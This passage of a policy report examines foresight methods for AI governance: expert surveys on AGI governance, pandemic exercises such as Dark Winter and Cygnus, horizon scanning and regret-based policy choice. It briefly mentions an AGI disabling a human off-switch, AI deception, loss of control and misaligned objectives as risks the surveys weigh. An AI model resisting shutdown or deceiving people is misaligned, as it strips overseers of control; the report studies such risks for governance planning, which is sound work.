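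Even for that narrower purpose, designers would have to record more than they do now. Armstrong describes a negotiation over journal royalties between a forecasting institute and the publisher John Wiley. People using their own judgement put the chance of a cancelled contract at 12 per cent. Role-plays ended in cancellation 42 per cent of the time, and the real contract was cancelled. Because most of the role-plays ended in agreement, the risk became clear only when the failures were counted. RAND has already repeated its scenarios often enough to begin counting. If it added a team for Beijing and recorded whether each run ended in mobilisation, cooperation or deadlock, officials would learn how often people fail to contain a crisis of that kind even when they are trying to.

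## Expert surveys across countries

A survey can collect the views of hundreds of people in dozens of countries, while a crisis game brings together about a dozen people for a few hours. This wider reach is useful for studying risks that cross borders. International bodies have used surveys to find out which AI risks experts worry about most and what kind of international agreement they would support. The results depend heavily on who answers and how the organisers phrase the questions.

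### How a Delphi survey works

The organisers of a classic Delphi survey choose a panel of experts and send them the same questions. The experts answer separately and give reasons. The organisers then send everyone a summary with the median answer, the spread of answers and the main reasons, but no names. Each expert can revise their answer, or keep it and explain why. The organisers base the next questionnaire on these replies, and usually stop after a few rounds, when the answers have settled.

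Suppose five experts estimate the chance that two rival states will sign an AI treaty by 2030. They answer 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60 per cent, so the median is 10. The expert who said 60 explains that officials on both sides have already drafted a text, which the others didn't know. In the second round the answers are 15, 25, 30, 35 and 60, and the median rises to 30. But if the expert who said 60 had instead felt out of step and moved down to 10, the group would have looked more united while ignoring the best information it had.

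Anonymity reduces this pressure, because a junior researcher can contradict a famous one and people can change their minds without embarrassment. It also means nobody has to defend a careless estimate in public.

A real-time Delphi replaces separate survey rounds with a website that stays open for weeks. Participants can read one another's comments and keep revising their own answers until the deadline. The Millennium Project, a non-profit foresight network based in Washington with more than 70 branches worldwide, used this method for *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (The Millennium Project, 2024).

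The real-time version is faster and suits busy people, but participants don't all see the same information. Someone who answers on the first day and never returns sees few of the others' reasons, while someone who joins on the last day can read nearly all of them before answering. The organisers can check how much this matters by counting how many people came back and changed their answers. The Millennium Project published no such count, so readers can't tell how much its results reflect an exchange of arguments rather than separate opinions, as in an ordinary poll.

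### What agreement shows

Experts who still agree after reading one another's reasons may all be wrong. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts and superforecasters debated their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, later compared the forecasts with AI's actual scores on three benchmarks. Both groups had underestimated progress. The experts had given the actual results probabilities of 21, 25 and 44 per cent, and the superforecasters had given them 9, 7 and 20 per cent.

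Experts may also agree only on generalities. In 2024 the OECD surveyed 166 experts about thresholds, the levels of risk or capability at which someone would have to act. The experts wanted thresholds to be verifiable and enforceable, and thought that neither companies nor governments should set them alone (OECD, 2025). They disagreed about what should happen when an AI system crosses one, which is what a government would most need to know. At a meeting to discuss these results, one expert suggested publishing the distribution of answers instead of relying on consensus. That is good advice for any Delphi survey, because a median of 5 out of 10 can come from a panel that mostly answered near 5 or from one split between high and low scores.

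### The Millennium Project's study of AGI governance

In the first phase of its study, the Millennium Project asked 55 leading figures on AGI from the United States, China, Russia, the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union 22 questions. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute funded this phase, according to *Future AI* (The Millennium Project, 2026). The results came out in August 2023 with a press release headed *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (The Millennium Project, 2023). The organisers had therefore publicly called for global cooperation almost three months before they opened the survey on how to arrange it.

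The second-phase survey ran from 15 November to 31 December 2023. 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and 229 answered at least one question. The Millennium Project defined AGI as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and act autonomously on new problems about as well as people or better. This is narrower than most definitions, because it excludes a system that matches human experts but can't edit its own code.

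Participants scored 41 possible requirements for governing AGI, and the organisers reported the share who gave each one a 9 or 10 out of 10. The most popular, at 75 per cent, was that an AGI must not be able to disable a human-controlled off-switch, followed at 74 per cent by the requirement that it always identify itself as AI. Respect for Asimov's fictional three laws of robotics reached 60 per cent, although one participant objected that Asimov had parodied them as contradictory. The least popular, at 28 per cent, was learning from the verification methods of the nuclear, chemical and biological weapons treaties. States have decades of experience with those treaties, so its low ranking may mean that few participants knew much about arms control.

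The executive summary nevertheless lists learning from these treaties first among its recommendations for the UN. It includes most of the requirements, popular or not, without their scores. A requirement with few 9s and 10s may still have received many 7s and 8s, but a minister who read only the summary could not tell which proposals had strong support.

### Five models with similar scores

Participants also judged how effective five models of global governance would be. The middle column of the table gives the published figures, and the last column is calculated from the published votes.

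| Model | High or very high, % | Low or very low, % |
|---|---|---|
| A body of governments, companies and other groups, helped by narrow AI systems | 51 | 20 |
| A UN AGI agency that shares some functions with existing international bodies | 47 | 24 |
| Decentralised development of AGI that nobody owns | 45 | 25 |
| The most powerful AI chips in a few centres under international supervision | 42 | 36 |
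| A UN AI agency with separate divisions for narrow AI and AGI | 41 | 26 |

Of the 179 people who rated the leading model, only 90 (50.3 per cent) thought its effectiveness would be high or very high. The published figure of 51 per cent comes from adding two rounded percentages. Even in a random sample of this size, each percentage would have a margin of error of about seven points either way, and this sample was not random.

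Participants rated each model separately instead of choosing one, so the same person could approve of all five. Some models are also compatible, since a UN agency could have two divisions and also supervise computing centres. The score for decentralised development is especially hard to interpret, because several participants commented that it would happen anyway. Some may have rated how likely it was instead of how well it would work.

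The low ratings differ more than the high ones. More than a third of participants expected little from international supervision of the chips, compared with a fifth for the leading coordination model. This helps diplomats, who need to know which proposals will meet resistance. But no model had clear support, and two nearly opposite ideas, a UN agency and an AGI that nobody owns, were rated two points apart. The survey therefore gives governments very little reason to prefer one form of coordination to another.

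### From the survey to the United Nations

In the third phase, five authors wrote five scenarios for AGI governance up to 2035, ranging "from failure to success". Unlike the first British set, these include a good future. The Millennium Project (2026) released them in August 2026 together with the earlier phases. Four of the five authors hold posts in the organisation, according to its announcement of the phase. The fifth, Ben Goertzel, founded SingularityNET, which the survey had named as an example of decentralised development. The authors favoured some forms of governance over others, which matters when using the scenarios to compare them.

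The study also led to a report for the UN. In September 2024, 230 political, business and academic figures signed the *Open letter to the President of UNGA* (The Millennium Project, 2024), which asked for a special session of the General Assembly on AGI. The Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of former presidents of the Assembly, then asked Jerome Glenn, the head of The Millennium Project, to form and chair an expert panel. According to the project's *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*, the request was based on the study. David Wood, one of the scenario authors, compares the council to Britain's House of Lords in a blog post, *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025), although the Lords can amend and delay laws and the council cannot.

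Glenn's panel included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, all in a personal capacity. Its report of 28 May 2025 warned that AGI could emerge within the decade. The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) lists what the panel wanted:

- a General Assembly session on AGI
- a global observatory to track progress and give early warning
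- a system for certifying that an AGI is safe
- consideration of a UN convention and an international agency.

The panel asked only for a feasibility study of a UN agency. This was sensible, since fewer than half of the survey's participants had rated either version of the agency as highly effective.

A year later the special session was still only a proposal. Glenn (2026) listed it among the points for discussion in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a set of slides for the council. He also quoted Bengio on the UN's separate scientific panel on AI, which has no working group on AGI. Bengio said that most of the panel's members worry much more about present harms, inequality, human rights and the concentration of power, and that the panel would mention deception by AI systems but not loss of control as a plausible consequence. He said the resistance came from "ordinary academics" as well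 as members with ties to industry.

This is one member's account, passed on by someone who shares his concerns. Still, it shows how much the choice of experts matters. The panel Glenn assembled to study AGI unanimously called for urgent action on it, while a panel with a wider remit had other priorities. A government that heard from only one panel would get a misleading picture of what experts think.

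### The OECD's 131 items

The OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures began in July 2023 with 54 experts from at least 21 countries. From that August, its members scored 131 items (43 risks, 21 benefits and 67 solutions). The OECD asked them to score importance to governments from 0 to 10, combining the size of an effect with its probability. They also scored "actionability" from 0 to 10, meaning how much a group of like-minded countries could achieve if they had the political will.

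An item that scored high on both importance and ease of action was a "policy opportunity". One that was important but hard to act on needed "heightened attention". The team also calculated the variance of the answers to measure how much the experts disagreed. If half the experts give an item 0 and half give it 10, the average is 5, the same as if everyone had given it 5, but the variance is 25 instead of zero.

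The definition of actionability causes a problem for global AI risks. If a risk can be reduced only when the United States and China both act, like-minded countries can do little about it by themselves, so it should get a low actionability score however serious it is. For its first scenarios, the team used items that ranked in the top fifth for importance and the upper half for actionability. That filter could easily have removed the risks for which coordination between rivals matters most. It didn't remove all of them, since one undesirable future involved international competition that drives down safety standards.

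Members raised some of these difficulties themselves. They warned that readers might mistake low actionability for low priority, and the OECD agreed to explain the difference. They said the survey had neglected the speed of AI progress, and the OECD promised forecasts with time horizons. Some also suspected that respondents had scored familiar ideas too highly.

The OECD's report, *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024), appeared in November 2024 and combined the experts' views with other research. It named ten priority risks, which the OECD's *AI's potential futures* summarises:

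- more sophisticated cyberattacks
- manipulation and disinformation
- races between companies or countries that put speed before safety
- AI systems whose objectives do not match human intentions
- excessive concentration of power
- accidents in critical systems
- invasive surveillance
- governments that cannot keep up with the technology
- opaque systems that nobody can hold to account
- worsening inequality.

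The ten policy priorities include liability rules, bans on the most harmful uses, more safety research, and shared global standards to keep competition from undermining safety. The last of these directly supports coordination. The list doesn't show how divided the group was on other matters. In June 2024 some members wanted a separate stream of work on AGI, while others thought the subject already received too much attention, and one said that large technology companies promoted it to raise money. The OECD also planned a separate exercise in which experts and superforecasters would estimate the probability of the risks and benefits, since an importance score doesn't show whether an expert thinks a harm is likely or very large.

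### AI in the Global Risks Report

The World Economic Forum's annual risk survey is much better known than either of these studies and uses a simpler method. Respondents answer once, without seeing anyone else's reasons. The survey for the Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) ran from 12 August to 22 September 2025, and the Forum used 1,302 of the 1,564 responses. The survey listed 33 risks, including "adverse outcomes of AI technologies".

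AI ranked 8th for 2026, 30th over two years and 5th over ten. The two-year period includes 2026, but AI ranked near the bottom for it because the questions were different. For 2026, respondents chose the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis, and AI came 8th with only 4 per cent of them, or about 50 people, choosing it. For the longer periods, they scored the severity of every risk from 1 to 7, and the Forum averaged the scores. A small, worried minority can therefore raise a risk's rank for 2026 but has little effect on its average score for the longer periods.

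The World Economic Forum suggests that respondents saw AI's dangers as distant, or as part of other risks such as armed conflict and disinformation. The second explanation matters because AI contributes to disinformation, which ranked 2nd over two years, and to cyber insecurity, which ranked 6th. If the Forum had counted AI, disinformation and cyber insecurity as one risk, AI would probably have ranked far higher.

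These rankings measure perceptions of risk rather than the probability of harm, and a change in rank may come from a change in respondents. AI rose one place in the ten-year ranking, but the World Economic Forum's ranking from the year before used only 909 responses. The rankings are most useful for showing what influential people already worry about. A diplomat who wants to put loss of control over AI on an agenda can expect a better hearing for a ten-year plan than for an emergency meeting.

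### Who answers, and what the organisers ask

Surveys on AGI rely on volunteers, and people who consider the subject unimportant have little reason to take part. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its branches and other contacts. The participant list includes 12 people in Sofia, where the project's Bulgarian branch is active, but only four in all of Africa and two in India. Glenn and other members of the organisation are also on the list, so they could answer their own survey.

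Of the participants who gave their gender, 76 per cent were men. About 60 per cent of the Forum's respondents and roughly two-thirds of the OECD's original group were men. The effect on the answers is unknown, because the Millennium Project did not publish results separately for men and women.

Sixty per cent of the Millennium Project's participants came from Europe and North America, and 3 per cent from Africa. This imbalance matters because a proposal to put powerful chips in a few supervised centres looks very different to people in a country that has hardly any of them. In the OECD group, some experts worried that developing countries would become "standard takers", following rules written by richer countries.

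Priorities differ between countries in ways that a single global average hides. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 11,000 business leaders in 116 economies about threats to their own country over the next two years. AI ranked first in Germany and second in Ghana, while the top five in Algeria and Angola included inflation and unemployment, but not AI.

The same experts appear in several of these projects. Russell took part in the Millennium Project's survey, sat on Glenn's UN panel and co-chairs the OECD group. At least four other members of the OECD group also answered the survey. Cass-Beggs, who co-wrote the Ottawa scenarios, and Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, attended the OECD group's first meeting. Organisers keep inviting these people for their expertise, but the overlap means that the projects' conclusions are not fully independent.

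Four of the Millennium Project's six questions about requirements asked what a UN AGI agency should do or certify, but none asked the most important question, whether there should be such an agency. Participants who opposed the idea could say so only through low scores or comments. Several did, including one who wrote that the UN "is not a trustworthy organization". A high score for a safeguard therefore shows only that participants would want it if the agency existed, not that they support creating the agency. All six questions were also limited to non-military systems, although one participant expected AGI to emerge first from military research.

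The Millennium Project, which organised the survey, has answered some of these objections. It looked beyond AI specialists because politicians, diplomats and lawyers would also have to create any system of governance. This is convincing, since a panel of computer scientists would have had gaps of its own. It regards the people who signed in without answering as readers who learned something from the proposals. Some critics doubted that the UN could enforce rules on AGI after failing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The Project replied that most participants recognised a common existential threat and hence the need for some global governance. This answer is weaker, because the Project never asked participants whether they accepted that reasoning.

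The OECD promised to recruit more women and held its second meeting in two sessions to suit different time zones. Its experts agreed from the start to record differences instead of forcing a consensus. Wider participation is possible. A United Nations advisory body on AI consulted more than 2,000 people, held over 50 sessions across all regions, and commissioned its own survey of AI risks.

The next survey of this kind could first ask whether states should coordinate on AGI at all, since better recruitment would not fix a question that assumes the answer. It could then have participants choose between a UN agency, an agreement among a few leading states, and national rules alone. Publishing the answers by region would show whether a proposal had support in the countries that would have to sign it.

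## What foresight achieved for pandemics and earlier technologies

No government has yet faced an AI emergency like the ones in RAND's games, so nobody can say whether those games have prepared anyone. Pandemics provide a test, because officials had rehearsed them for about two decades before one arrived in 2020. For each exercise, we can ask what the organisers foresaw, what they recommended, what governments did afterwards, and whether governments would have done it without the exercise.

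A government may fail to foresee a danger, foresee it but do nothing, or prepare for the wrong version of it. A wider search for threats would help with the first failure but not the second, where officials already have the warning and lack a deadline, a budget or the will to act on it. A government that has prepared for the wrong version needs to consider more scenarios.

### Dark Winter and the smallpox vaccine

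On 22 and 23 June 2001, twelve current and former US officials played the National Security Council during a simulated smallpox attack that began in Oklahoma City. Former senator Sam Nunn played the president. The country had 12 million doses of vaccine for 280 million people. Within two weeks in the scenario, the doses had run out, crowds were rioting at clinics, and more than 1,000 people were dead.

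Lakoff writes in *Unprepared* that the organisers had largely settled this ending in advance. They looked at 34 European smallpox outbreaks and took their transmission rate from one in Yugoslavia in 1972 because it would produce a cascading crisis, although they did not think it the most likely rate. No decision open to the players could have averted disaster. Barrett adds in *Dark Winter and the Spring of 1972* that the organisers ignored the social conditions of the Yugoslav epidemic, which fell mainly on marginalised Kosovan Albanians. The exercise was therefore poor evidence of how bad an attack would be, but the vaccine shortage was real, and anyone could confirm it from the size of the stockpile.

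The organisers wanted to "catalyze actions", and they briefed Vice President Dick Cheney in September 2001. Pitt Med, the magazine of the medical school that later hired several of them, reports that the government ordered new vaccine within a week. However, the order dates in a press release from the US health department, HHS (2001), make the briefing's success less clear.

| Date | Event | New vaccine on order |
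|---|---|---|
| September 2000 | First contract with the company Acambis | 40 million doses by 2004 |
| June 2001 | Dark Winter | No change |
| September 2001 | Larger, faster contract with Acambis | 54 million doses by late 2002 |
| November 2001 | Additional contract | 155 million more doses by the end of 2002 |

The first order came nine months before Dark Winter, and the largest came after the attacks of 11 September and the anthrax letters that followed. Even Pitt Med's friendly account says that most people who heard about the exercise before September were not terribly alarmed. Most likely, the attacks made the government willing to spend and the exercise helped it decide what to buy. Personal connections probably mattered too. D. A. Henderson, who founded the Johns Hopkins centre behind the exercise, was running HHS's preparedness office by November 2001.

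In December 2002, the government went further and announced that it would vaccinate 500,000 military personnel and as many health and emergency workers, then millions more people. After Dark Winter, Nunn had told Congress that emergency workers would need vaccination well before an attack. But in November 2001, HHS had judged an outbreak substantially less likely than serious complications from the vaccine. By August 2003, only about 38,000 civilian health workers had received it, according to PBS (2003), less than 8 per cent of the target.

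The Institute of Medicine's *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) attributes the poor response largely to the government's failure to explain the program. Officials set a much higher vaccination target than their own immunisation advisers had suggested, gave only vague reasons, and repeatedly assured people there was no sign of an imminent attack. Many health workers decided that a known medical risk wasn't worth taking. The institute also found that nobody had systematically assessed whether the country had become better prepared.

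The stockpile and the vaccination campaign relied on the same scenario, but the stockpile was much easier to justify. The November order cost about $430 million, at $2.76 a dose, and the vaccine could do no medical harm while it sat in storage. The campaign asked people to accept a risk immediately, so they reasonably wanted to know how likely an attack was, but the scenario did not include a probability.

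Money also could not solve every problem Dark Winter raised. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* describes how state and federal officials in the exercise fought over who controlled the vaccine and who could isolate patients. Large amounts of funding followed the exercise and the anthrax attack, but *Bioterrorism and Pandemic Response* (2017) reports that assessments of the US response to Ebola in 2014–2016 led to the conclusion that the country still had not learned Dark Winter's lessons.

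### Britain's influenza plan

Exercise Cygnus, in October 2016, was much larger and more official. For three days, more than 950 people from government departments, the health service, local emergency groups and six prisons responded to a simulated influenza pandemic already in its seventh week. In the scenario, the virus would infect up to half the population and kill between 200,000 and 400,000 people. The exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and the conclusion that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

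*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, gives the best account of what happened next. Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017 without mentioning its main conclusion. They set up a board to carry out the improvements, but their committee never met again. The board did not meet for a year from November 2018. In June 2020, with the pandemic under way, the government had still not finished acting on 14 of the 22 lessons.

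Several witnesses blamed the delay on preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal, which had taken staff away from pandemic work. Oliver Dowden, a minister at the time, argued that those preparations also helped, because the government had recruited about 15,000 extra staff it could redeploy. But the board had missed its original deadline of early 2018 before the no-deal work peaked, and Hallett concludes that it would have been late anyway.

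Besides the delays, the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its 2019 risk assessment put the worst case at 820,000 deaths for influenza and 200 for a new infectious disease. It had no scenario between the two, and none for a new virus that spread as widely as influenza. Planners also assumed they could not stop an influenza pandemic, so they prepared to treat the sick and manage the dead. They did little work on mass testing, contact tracing or quarantine.

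Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's civil emergencies unit, told the inquiry that nobody can plan for everything and that her staff lacked the capacity for many pandemic scenarios. Her point is reasonable, and Hallett accepts that influenza was and remains the greatest pandemic risk, but a second large scenario would have been enough to expose the gap. Two other coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had already caused deadly outbreaks, and in 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) added an unknown "Disease X" to its list of priorities.

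British officials had even rehearsed a coronavirus outbreak. In Exercise Alice, held in February 2016, an imaginary MERS outbreak grew from three patients to 50 cases with 650 contacts. Participants discussed how South Korea had quarantined about 17,000 people the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a plan to scale up testing, a comparison of quarantine with self-isolation, and a paper on South Korea's experience. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone. Local councils, which would have had to support people in isolation, did not learn of the exercise until 2022.

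Hallett is probably right that Britain would have been far better prepared if it had acted on its exercises, but some would have helped much more than others. Completing all 22 lessons from Cygnus would have strengthened hospitals and care homes without creating a mass testing system, because Cygnus did not cover stopping the virus early. The dozen forgotten actions from Alice, a far smaller exercise, might have been more valuable.

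After outbreaks of MERS and SARS, South Korea and Taiwan built systems that let them find and isolate COVID-19 cases quickly in January 2020. They differ in many other ways from countries that had prepared through exercises, but the comparison suggests that a frightening epidemic can move a government to act more than a well-run exercise can.

Hallett recommends holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, publishing a report within three months of each civil emergency exercise, and producing an action plan within six months that states who will do what. Hallett also recommends that outsiders challenge the design. These reforms are cheap and address the right weakness, because a minister who has published a deadline will find it harder to let a board stop meeting. The UK government responded in July 2024 by announcing a review of national resilience, and it held a national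 pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in autumn 2025. The government will be better judged by whether it completes the resulting actions than by the exercise itself.

### Two American exercises in 2019

HHS ran the Crimson Contagion exercises from January to August 2019. In the scenario, tourists carry a new influenza virus from China around the world, and 110 million Americans are expected to fall ill. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) begins its findings with problems in legal authority, funding and planning. According to HuffPost, The New York Times found that the Trump administration had done little about many of the lessons.

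That criticism needs qualifying, because the final report is dated January 2020 and no government could have changed its laws and budget before the virus arrived. A stronger criticism is that the problems were old. The Democratic majority on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) describes decades of warnings about poor planning. On this view, officials mostly learned from Crimson Contagion what their predecessors had already heard. According to Pulse Uganda's *Before virus outbreak, a cascade of warnings went unheeded*, the office that ran the exercise had received some of its money from the emergency funds that Congress approved for Ebola, so here too a real epidemic had led to funding for preparation.

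Event 201, held in New York on 18 October 2019, came closer to the actual threat because its scenario was a fictional coronavirus pandemic. Fifteen leaders from government, business and public health discussed medical supplies, trade and travel, the economy, and communication with the public. The World Economic Forum, the Gates Foundation and a health security centre at Johns Hopkins University hosted the exercise.

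Event 201's scenario closely resembled Covid-19, but a coronavirus was an obvious choice after SARS and MERS, and the organisers did not claim to be forecasting. One of them, Eric Toner, described such exercises as "primarily educational tools" in Contagion's *Johns Hopkins initiative hopes to better prepare for pandemics*. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2020) and its partners published seven recommendations for cooperation between governments and companies on 17 January 2020, 18 days after American health officials learned of the outbreak in China. It is hard to credit the exercise with any policy that was in place when the pandemic began.

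### Exercises with several countries

Dark Winter and Cygnus each concerned one government, whereas AI risks that cross borders require several governments to act. Atlantic Storm, a 2005 exercise, simulated national leaders' response to a smallpox attack on several countries. The leaders were reluctant to share vaccine. The United States had enough for its whole population and Canada for about a fifth of its people, according to Relias Media's *Bioterror game finds nations reticent to share smallpox vaccine post-attack*. Rich countries behaved much the same way with the first Covid vaccines 15 years later. The exercise had correctly identified the conflict of interest, but governments had not agreed on a rule for sharing that could withstand it.

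*Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats* (Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac, 2021) describes an online exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, held with the Munich Security Conference in March 2021. The 19 participants included the head of China's disease control agency, a US National Security Council official and the head of WHO's emergencies programme. In the scenario, an altered monkeypox virus appears in the fictional country of Brinia. The participants later learn that terrorists made it with the help of laboratory scientists in a neighbouring country. The virus has killed about 270 million people by the end of the scenario.

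Participants disliked WHO's all-or-nothing international alarm because officials tend to wait for certainty before declaring a full emergency. They preferred graded warnings, like those for hurricanes. They also wanted governments to agree on conditions that would automatically trigger certain measures. They accepted that this would cause some false alarms, since a late response to a fast-growing epidemic does far more harm than a false alarm.

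The scenario left out one of the hardest problems in international cooperation, a government that hides an outbreak or a laboratory accident. Brinia reports its outbreak promptly and welcomes foreign investigators, which Yassif and colleagues themselves call arguably a "best case". Concealment would have tested the participants far more, especially with American and Chinese officials in the same meeting.

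NTI wrote the recommendations after the exercise and did not ask participants to endorse them. Several concerned projects that it was already promoting, so the exercise served partly to win support for existing ideas. What followed was mixed:

- **A biosecurity body.** NTI wanted an organisation to reduce the risks of new biotechnology. It helped to launch one, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, in Geneva in 2024.
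- **A preparedness fund.** NTI asked for at least $10 billion a year. The World Bank opened the Pandemic Fund in 2022, with initial pledges of well under that amount.
- **Graded warnings.** In 2024, WHO's member states agreed to add a "pandemic emergency" level above the existing alarm.
- **An investigation team.** NTI proposed a UN mechanism for outbreaks of unknown origin. This was still only a proposal in 2025.

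NTI can take much of the credit for the biosecurity body because it did the work itself, but that work began before the exercise. The fund and the new alarm level had many other supporters, and Covid-19 gave governments an overwhelming reason to act. The proposed investigation team, which would have required states to accept outside scrutiny, made the least progress.

A real monkeypox outbreak began to spread internationally in May 2022, the month in which NTI's fictional attack takes place. The match was a coincidence, and the real outbreak was far milder. Such matches don't prove foresight, because many exercises match no real event.

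### Horizon scanning in biology

An exercise can only test a danger that someone has already thought of. Horizon scanning, the systematic search for early signs of change, is meant to find the others. Usually, each expert proposes a few developments that are not yet widely known. Everyone scores the full list privately, and the organisers drop the lowest-scoring items. The group then meets to discuss the rest and scores them again.

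In *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Wintle and colleagues (2017) used this approach to narrow 70 issues to 20, favouring those that were new, could have global effects and were little known outside the field. Kemp and colleagues repeated the scan in 2020 with a larger and more international group of 38 people. WHO's 2021 scan of dual-use research, which could do harm as well as good, ended with 15 priorities, grouped by how soon they might matter.

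Scoring can remove the very issues a scan is meant to find. Suppose nine experts give an issue 10 points out of 100, and the tenth, who knows the subject best, gives it 100. The average is 19, so the issue ranks below any familiar worry that everyone scores at 40. The tenth expert can try to persuade the others in discussion, but only if the issue passes the first round of scoring. Organisers could reduce the problem by letting each expert keep one item on the list regardless of its score.

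Researchers rarely go back to check a horizon scan. Sutherland and colleagues (2019) reviewed a scan of 15 conservation issues after ten years and judged that five, including microplastic pollution, had caused widespread effects, while three had not emerged at all. That is a respectable result for a method that looks for obscure subjects. However, the review does not show how many important developments the scan missed, and some of the reviewers had worked on the original scan.

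Scans are also less closely linked to decisions than exercises are. A list of 20 issues usually has no budget or responsible minister attached. In 2022, WHO did follow its scan with a framework for governing risky biological research, but governments are free to ignore it.

### Nanotechnology and anticipatory governance

The United States tried to build foresight into nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, while the field was still young. A 2003 law required the federal research programme to address ethical, legal and environmental concerns. From 2005 the National Science Foundation funded a centre at Arizona State University to study them. Its director, David Guston, called the approach anticipatory governance, which combined public discussion, scenarios of how the technology might develop, and social scientists working alongside laboratory researchers.

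The clearest results came from laboratories, where Erik Fisher, a social scientist, and his colleagues regularly asked researchers why they had chosen a particular material or method and what else they could have done. Some researchers changed their experiments or safety practices as a result. This is encouraging evidence that reflection can change technical work with little effort, but it comes largely from people who developed the approach, and the changes were small.

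National policy was less impressive. In a 2008 review, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, found that the federal plan for research on nanotechnology's health and environmental risks lacked essential elements of a strategy. The government had foreseen the need for safety research and had written the concern into law, but its agencies had not organised the work well. The lack of a nanotechnology disaster since then proves little, because the technology turned out to be less dramatic than many people had expected.

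### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

AI is developing faster than any of these precedents. Nearly four years after Cygnus, the British government had not finished acting on most of the exercise's lessons. METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete rose about 180-fold in under two years. A national exercise every three years may suit pandemics, but an AI exercise on that schedule would test officials against systems no longer in use.

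How a government can act on a warning depends just as much on who owns the technology. When the US government wanted smallpox vaccine, which nobody had made for the country since 1983, it offered companies contracts to make more. A government worried about a dangerous AI system might have to ask a company to stop selling its most profitable product, and might depend on that company to explain the danger. The nanotechnology programme could influence laboratories partly because public money paid for the research. Private investors fund most frontier AI, so governments would usually need regulation or purchasing power instead. But only a few companies build the most capable systems, so governments can reach them more easily than thousands of biology laboratories.

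A virus also has no strategy. As Lakoff points out, Dark Winter needed no opposing team because nature was the only opponent once the attack had happened. In an AI crisis, rival states and companies would react to every measure a government took, and an AI system might too. Pandemic exercises are therefore a better guide to gaps within a government, such as missing plans and unclear authority, than to how governments would deal with one another.

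The largest difference between pandemics and AI may be that no country has yet been through a major AI disaster. Smallpox vaccine orders grew after real attacks, and the East Asian countries that contained Covid-19 early had learned from real epidemics. AI exercises have to persuade governments to act before any disaster has happened, and pandemic exercises seldom managed that alone. They did better when officials could buy something specific, or when the organisers built the institution themselves.

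## Choosing policies that hold up in several futures

Pandemic exercises had the most effect when officials could buy something specific afterwards, but AI scenarios rarely point to a single purchase. A ministry that has read five scenarios for 2030 still has to choose between promoting AI, restricting it and waiting, and a measure that seems sensible in one scenario may seem unwise in another.

### Stress tests and regret

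Officials stress-test a policy by assuming each scenario comes true in turn, then working out how the policy would perform and where it would fail. A robust policy performs acceptably in all or most of the scenarios, though it need not be the best in any of them.

A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between what it yields and what the best policy for that scenario would have yielded. Climate economists use a rule that picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, according to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025). They also use a "max-min" rule, which picks the policy whose worst result is least bad. According to the same paper, max-min is often too conservative.

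A no-regret measure is worth its cost in every scenario. Money spent on precautions is partly wasted if the danger never comes, so few measures meet that standard, and "low-regret" is usually the more accurate term.

### An invented example

Suppose a government is considering three policies and three possible futures, in which AI progress slows, continues at its present pace or takes off. Policy A only promotes adoption. Policy B imposes strict licensing on AI developers now. Policy C builds up monitoring and agrees on triggers, defined events that will bring stricter rules into force. Officials score each policy from 0 to 10 in each future. The scores are invented, and the regrets are in brackets.

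| Policy | Slow | Continued | Take-off | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: promote adoption only | 9 (0) | 6 (1) | 0 (7) | 7 |
| B: strict licensing now | 3 (6) | 6 (1) | 7 (0) | 6 |
| C: monitoring and triggers | 7 (2) | 7 (0) | 5 (2) | 2 |

The best available scores are 9 in the slow future and 7 in each of the other futures. Policy A does very well if progress slows but scores 7 points less than licensing in a take-off. Licensing does well in a take-off but poorly if progress slows. Policy C is never more than 2 points behind the best policy in any future, so it holds up best across them.

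C also wins under max-min, because its worst score is 5. A fourth policy that scored 5.5 in every future would beat C under max-min, although it would score only half a point more than C in a take-off and 1.5 points less in each of the other two futures. C would still win under the regret rule, because the fourth policy's largest regret would be 3.5.

### Why probabilities still matter

Policy C scored best without anyone estimating how likely a take-off is. Now suppose the government gives the continued future a 20 per cent chance and divides the other 80 per cent between the slow future and a take-off. Each policy's expected score is the sum of its scores in the three futures, each multiplied by that future's probability.

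| Chance of take-off | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5 | 4.0 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 6.6 | 4.4 | 6.6 |
| 30% | 5.7 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| 60% | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

A has a higher expected score than C until the chance of a take-off reaches 20 per cent, and licensing overtakes C at about 57 per cent. The minister therefore only needs to judge whether the probability is below 20 per cent, above 57 per cent or in between. This is much easier than estimating it exactly, but it is still a judgement about probability. A minister who puts the chance of a take-off at 5 per cent and still chooses C accepts an expected score about one point lower in return for a better result if a take-off happens.

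Informed people could easily disagree about which side of the line they are on. The cautious experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied a nearly 8 per cent chance of AGI arriving within five years, while AI 2027 forecasts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. If those events are treated as a take-off, the two forecasts would lead to different policy choices from the same table.

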